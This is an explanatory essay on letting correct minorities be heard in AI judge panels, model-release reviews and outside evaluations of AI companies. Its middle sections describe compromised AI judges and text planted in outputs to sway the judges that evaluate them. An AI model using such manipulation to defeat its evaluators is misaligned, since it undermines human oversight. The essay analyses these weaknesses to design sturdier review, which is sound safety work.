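Logic puzzles suit discussion because any model can check an argument against the characters' statements. Shu's judges had less to gain from discussion because they saw only short excerpts of each other's reasoning and their first verdicts were already right 92% of the time. Judges can check a pharmacist's objection, as they can an argument about a puzzle, if it points to a dosing table they can all read. If they see only a vote for "unsafe", their situation is closer to that of Shu's judges.

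Another approach is to control which answers each model sees. Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, trained a controller that chooses which of the other models' answers each model reads after each round, based on how similar the answers are and without knowing which are correct. With a small open model playing every role, average accuracy on four question-answering tests was 73.7%, compared with 65.5% for ordinary debate and 68.2% for a simple majority vote. Choosing whose answers each model read mattered more than any other part of the method. The paper doesn't report how many correct minorities the method saved, and the models were answering questions rather than judging outputs.

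### Letting a minority veto an approval

A simpler way to protect dissenters is to require fewer rejections to block an output. This suits AI judges because they approve too easily. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback that AI models had written for students on 366 faulty Python programs. Human experts had labeled the feedback from six of those models, and about 7.5% of it was wrong. Most judges approved over 96% of the good feedback but rejected less than 25% of the bad.

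If an AI judge rejects 25% of bad feedback and 4% of good feedback, its rejections are much stronger evidence than its approvals. A rejection multiplies the odds that the feedback is bad by 0.25/0.04, or about 6, while an approval divides them by only 0.96/0.75, or about 1.3. If several such judges made independent errors, one rejection would outweigh seven approvals.

Jain and colleagues compared a majority vote with a rule under which any four of the 14 judges can reject the feedback. The majority vote caught 19.2% of the bad feedback. The four-judge veto caught 30.9% and wrongly rejected 4.5% of the good feedback. In 1,000 pieces of feedback, the veto would catch about 23 bad pieces and reject about 42 good ones. It is therefore better than approving everything if letting a bad piece through does at least 1.8 times as much harm as losing a good one.

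Shared errors limit what the veto can do. With independent judges of the kind just described, feedback that exactly four judges rejected would be bad about 91% of the time. In practice, only about 36% of the feedback that four or more judges rejected was bad. The judges unanimously approved 26% of the bad feedback, so no voting rule could have caught it.

The right number of rejections also depends on the task. Jain and colleagues compared the results with the experts' labels and found that four worked best, so a company would need some labeled examples of its own to choose a number.

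### If one judge is compromised

A veto that keeps a correct judge from being outvoted gives a compromised judge the same power. The next table shows how many of 14 judges an attacker would have to control to guarantee each outcome, regardless of the honest judges' verdicts.

| Rejections needed to block an output | Judges needed to block any good output | Judges needed to approve any bad output |
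|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 14 |
| 4 | 4 | 11 |
| 7 (a majority must approve) | 7 | 8 |

The last two numbers in each row add up to 15, so lowering the bar for a veto makes it easier to block good outputs and harder, by the same amount, to force bad ones through. A company that fears dangerous approvals more than needless rejections should accept a low bar, even though one or two compromised judges could then block many good outputs.

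Attackers often need fewer judges than the table shows, because honest judges also make mistakes. If three honest judges wrongly reject a good output, one compromised judge can cast the fourth vote. In Jain and colleagues' study, nearly 70% of the bad feedback passed the four-judge veto without any attack.

An attacker may be able to sway an AI judge without controlling it, because judges read the output they evaluate and a model or user could include text meant to influence them. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested 15 attacks on AI judges and found that some had high success rates, especially in combination. None of the eight defenses it tested offered the best balance of security, usefulness and cost. If the same text swayed several judges on a panel, a rule built to withstand one bad judge could fail.

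In *RoPoLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) ran the most direct test of faulty judges. They drew panels from 13 open models, had them score answers on several qualities, and corrupted up to half of the scores. They then compared the average with the geometric median, one of the attack-resistant rules from federated learning.

The geometric median had about 19% less error than the average when the corrupted scores were plausible individually but odd in combination. Its error was up to a thousand times smaller than the average's when corrupted scores could lie far outside the scale, but a company could discard such scores. The average did better when the judges made only ordinary random errors.

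The geometric median can be useful even without an attacker, because AI judges also malfunction. In one multilingual test, the smallest model gave unreadable output on 33% of the prompts, and the system recorded each one as a score of zero. Acharya and colleagues didn't test how often the geometric median also suppresses a correct dissenter.

In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) instead trained a rule to combine scores from ten judges, each of which rated one quality, such as truthfulness or clarity. When the researchers skewed the scores, for example by making them too generous, the plain average became up to 40% worse at predicting preferences, while the trained rule stayed fairly stable. But the skewed judges still ranked the answers in the same order, so the test provides little evidence about an attack on one chosen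 answer.

The harmlessness judge was among those that contributed least to the trained rule, because its scores did little to predict what the simulated raters preferred. If that judge alone objected to a dangerous answer, the combined score would probably change very little.

None of these experiments tested a compromised judge on a panel with a minority veto or with a classifier like He and colleagues'. A company could run such a test cheaply. It chooses the judges, so attackers can't add fake accounts, and it can repeatedly test each judge on the same answers, already known to be right or wrong. This would immediately expose a judge that rejects everything, but it would miss one that misjudges only answers that mention a particular product, unless some of the test answers mentioned that product.

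## Separate channels for dissent

A company can let a few objectors trigger an investigation, a delay, a second review or a published dissent without giving them a veto.

### Two thresholds instead of one

A *k-of-n rule* changes a decision when at least k of n reviewers object. Suppose a company has nine people review each new AI model, and three objections block its release. In one case the model is safe, but a competitor has bribed two reviewers to object. In another the model is dangerous, but only two reviewers know enough to notice. With two objections each, both models are released, which is right in the first case and wrong in the second. If the company lowers the threshold to two, both models are blocked.

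A *two-threshold design* lets one objection open an inquiry but requires a larger group, such as five of the nine, to stop a release. Investigators can then run tests or examine documents that the votes don't reflect, which gives them a way to tell the two pairs apart.

The table shows how often the company would release the model under each rule. It assumes that every reviewer who is neither bribed nor informed objects 5% of the time, whether or not the model is safe, and that an inquiry reaches the right answer 90% of the time.

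| Rule | Safe model, nine honest reviewers | Safe model, two bribed reviewers | Dangerous model, two informed reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three objections stop the release | 99% | 70% | 70% |
| One objection stops the release | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| One objection opens an inquiry, five stop the release | 96% | 90% | 10% |

Under the first rule, each pair has a 30% chance that one of the other seven reviewers will supply the third objection by accident. Only the inquiry produces different results for the two pairs, and the difference depends on how accurate the investigators are. If they were right half the time, each pair would have a 50% chance of stopping the release.

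Letting a single objection trigger an inquiry means spending time on false alarms. With nine honest reviewers, 37% of safe models would trigger one. Requiring two objections would cut that to 7%, but then an expert who was the only one to notice a problem couldn't start an inquiry.

The higher threshold also matters, because if three objections still stopped a release outright, the bribed pair would block a safe model 37% of the time instead of 10%. Once small groups can get an inquiry, a company can raise the threshold for an outright stop without ignoring them.

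The company also has to decide whether to delay the release until the inquiry ends. Waiting lets one bribed reviewer hold up any model, though a fixed deadline limits the delay. Releasing the model first means people may use a dangerous model during the inquiry. If anyone can download the model, the inquiry may come too late, since the company can't recall the copies.

### Wrong approvals and wrong rejections

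*Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) studies how organizations should choose projects when their reviewers make mistakes. In a *hierarchy*, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a *polyarchy*, a project that one reviewer rejects can go to another, and one approval is enough.

*Human fallibility and economic organization* (1985) gives the formulas for two reviewers who each approve a project with probability p. The hierarchy accepts it with probability p², and the polyarchy with probability p(2 − p). If each reviewer approves 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, the results are:

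| Structure | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 30% |
| Hierarchy of two | 64% | 9% |
| Polyarchy of two | 96% | 51% |

Neither structure is better in general. If half of all projects are good, the hierarchy does better when a bad project loses more than about three-quarters of what a good one earns. A company that fears a catastrophic release should therefore lean toward the hierarchy. But a hierarchy of nine such reviewers, where any one of them can veto a project, would accept only 13% of good projects.

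An inquiry keeps the strict first review but gives rejected models a second chance, as a polyarchy does. In the nine-reviewer example, it raises the share of safe models released from 63% under a single veto to 96%. It also saves effort, because the company investigates only the models that somebody has objected to. Because evaluation takes effort, Sah and Stiglitz include its cost in their analysis, and they find that the best committee size and level of consensus depend on the circumstances.

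### The case against single vetoes

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) makes the best-known argument against letting one person decide for everyone. It considers several people who all want what is best for the group, and who can each take an action that would affect all the others. If each acts on their own judgment, the action will happen more often than it should, because only one person has to overestimate its benefits.

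*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winning bidder may have overpaid because everyone else valued the item less.

Vetoes have the same problem in reverse. Suppose releasing a model would do one unit of net good, and each reviewer's estimate has an independent, bell-curve error with a standard deviation of one unit. Each reviewer then has a 16% chance of concluding that the release would do net harm. With nine reviewers, the chance that at least one does so is 79%. If any of them can veto the release, the company will usually withhold a beneficial model even when every reviewer is honest.

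Under the *principle of conformity* in the paper's title, people in this position should give some weight to the group's view. One reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support this principle. Conformity can also suppress correct objections, as when AI judges withdrew theirs after seeing that most of the others disagreed.

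The calculation also assumes that everyone's information is equally good. If one of the nine reviewers has seen a test result that the others haven't, that reviewer's objection is better informed than the others' guesses, even if it is also the most pessimistic.

The unilateralist's curse is a strong argument against letting one person permanently veto a release, but a much weaker one against letting one person request an inquiry. Reviewers will request too many inquiries for the same reason they would veto too many releases, but each unnecessary inquiry only takes time and perhaps causes a short delay.

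### How attackers could defeat an inquiry

An attacker who wants a dangerous model released could keep investigators busy with false reports. Suppose the investigators can handle ten cases a month. Four honest reviewers each report one real problem, and two attackers each file 18 false reports. If the investigators choose cases at random, each real problem has a one-in-four chance of being investigated that month.

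If the company instead takes one case from each person in turn, it reaches all four real problems within the first six cases. This works only if the company knows who its reviewers are, since an attacker with 36 accounts would get 36 turns. Taking turns also delays cases from an expert who finds ten real problems in the same month.

Alternatively, the company could give each reviewer two objections a year. Two attackers could then file at most four false objections. But an honest reviewer who had already made two mistaken objections couldn't report a real danger later that year. Returning an objection whenever an inquiry upholds it would help reviewers who are usually right. As with the Influence Limiter, though, newcomers would have little room for error.

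Flooding can also do lasting damage because investigators may learn to treat objections as worthless and stop investigating them. If only one objection in twenty is right, an investigator who dismisses every case unread will be right 95% of the time and will look excellent on a simple accuracy record.

The company could catch this by planting cases with known defects. One planted case for every nine real ones would add 11% to the workload and slightly delay the review of honest objections. The planted cases would have to look like real ones, which is difficult for problems nobody has seen before.

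Investigators may also go easy on a decision because they were chosen by the managers who made it, as most of the panel was in the Palo Verde case. Planted cases wouldn't reveal this bias if the investigators were careful with everything except their own managers' decisions. Including some investigators the managers don't control would address it more directly, though outsiders take longer to understand a technical dispute.

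A company could require objectors to submit a failed test, a document or a reproducible example. This would make false objections harder to produce and give investigators something to check, but it would have excluded the GPT-4o testers' vague concerns. The company could instead let anyone request a brief inquiry without evidence and require evidence only for a longer one.

**Penalties for baseless objections.** Suppose an inquiry costs one unit and a missed defect costs 20. By the cost rule for alarms, an inquiry is worthwhile whenever an objection has more than a 5% chance of being right. But if reviewers lose as much from a rejected objection as they gain from an upheld one, they will object only when they are more than 50% sure, and the company will never hear about the concerns in between. To persuade a reviewer who is 5% sure, the company would have to make the reward for being right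 at least 19 times the penalty for being wrong.

A company could punish only deliberate lies. That would be fairer, but lies are hard to prove, and an honest reviewer may still worry that an angry manager will mistake an error for a lie. Penalties may also fail to deter well-paid attackers.

### Formal dissent at two US agencies

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process for differing professional opinions works much like the lower threshold. A single employee can get a panel to review a decision and can appeal if management rejects the objection, but can't overturn the decision alone.

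Employees filed fewer than three formal challenges a year between 2004 and 2014, so too many filings have hardly been a problem. The low number could mean that staff settle most disagreements informally, or that many think a formal challenge isn't worth the trouble.

One of the agency's reviews led to improvements even though the panel found the original work appropriate. A company that counted only overturned decisions would therefore underestimate what its inquiries achieve.

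Under NASA's procedure, people involved in a decision can agree, disagree but support the decision, or disagree and file a formal dissent. A dissent goes to successively higher managers and can reach the head of the agency. The two sides prepare a joint account of the facts they agree on and their separate positions, so a manager can see whether they disagree about the facts or about how much risk to accept.

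In 2006, NASA's safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, opposed launching the space shuttle *Discovery* because foam insulation on part of its fuel tank might break off. Falling foam had led to the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* and its crew three years earlier. O'Connor and Scolese recorded their objection but didn't appeal, since the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if *Discovery* was damaged. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, approved the launch, and *Discovery* returned safely.

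The shuttle's safe return doesn't show that O'Connor and Scolese were wrong. If the shuttle had a 1% chance of being destroyed by foam, it would still have returned safely 99 times out of 100. Their objection made Griffin responsible for knowingly accepting the risk, whereas an ordinary vote would have recorded only that they lost. The risk was easier to accept because the crew could take refuge on the station.

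### Outside evaluators of AI companies

AI companies have begun to give outside evaluators access to internal evidence and the right to publish their conclusions. Publication can lead customers, journalists or lawmakers to investigate, although it doesn't stop a release.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a published partial dissent by reviewers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions was low. The reviewers' best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of the company's safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

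Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing from the company but kept its conclusions. This is a good sign, though readers can't know whether a company would veto a more damaging review.

That review relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes much deeper access for a METR team, which will publish its own risk assessments. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can't veto the team's findings. It can require redactions within set categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

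**When the evidence is secret.** METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted details could help other AI developers move faster.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. METR based this on internal data and about fifteen interviews with staff. The public can't check how well that evidence supports the estimate.

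METR published a related disagreement the same day. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

METR was free to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and which conclusions depended on them. This is better than silence, but readers can't see the redacted material, so they still have to decide how much to trust METR.

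A third party who can see all the evidence could help. On December 4, 2026, the chair of a UK parliamentary committee asked Anthropic to share an unredacted copy of METR's report in confidence (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Anthropic had declined an earlier request on commercial grounds. Confidential access would let the committee examine the evidence without giving it to competitors, as long as nobody leaked it.

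The unilateralist's curse is a reason for some control over what evaluators publish. If each of several evaluators could alone reveal a dangerous technique, it would become public as soon as one of them wrongly judged it harmless. But if a company alone decides what to redact, it can withhold a finding that every evaluator would publish, and it has a commercial interest in that decision.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Under their terms, the company can ask evaluators to delay publication and redact confidential information.

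Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an agreement under which Transluce will spend six weeks examining the tests that OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee.

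*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research's terms, under which OpenAI can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable. The next table compares these arrangements.

| Evaluation | What the company can do | What the evaluator can disclose |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review for Anthropic | Veto the review or redact any part (Anthropic did neither) | The review in full |
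| METR's November assessment of Anthropic | Redact any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether findings depended on it |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Request redactions and withhold results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Request redactions and decline to confirm what employees said | How redactions and refusals limit its conclusions |

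Transluce's ban on results about internal-only models could hide the earliest warnings, because problems may first appear in models that the company hasn't released. The board's committee would still learn of them, but its members would have to act without public pressure.

The restrictions on conversations with employees matter most to a correct minority inside the company. Apollo can't publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. These rules prevent an employee from planting a false story, but they also give the company some control over true ones.

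NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That employee therefore couldn't raise a concern with Apollo in private. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

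Some limits on contact between employees and evaluators are reasonable, because secrets could otherwise leak through an evaluator. A company could still let any employee send the evaluators a concern confidentially, and restrict what the evaluators publish instead of whom they hear from. The evaluators would then spend some time on false reports, as in the two-threshold design.

Evaluators also depend on the company for future access. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, but METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. Losing access would penalize an evaluator for dissent, even if it was right. Transluce likewise takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves Transluce's embedded staff and decides on its requests for more access.

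A law that guaranteed access would keep companies from punishing critical evaluators by denying it to them. The law would also need a process for removing evaluators who leaked secrets or made things up, preferably a process the company didn't control. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15, 2026 how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.
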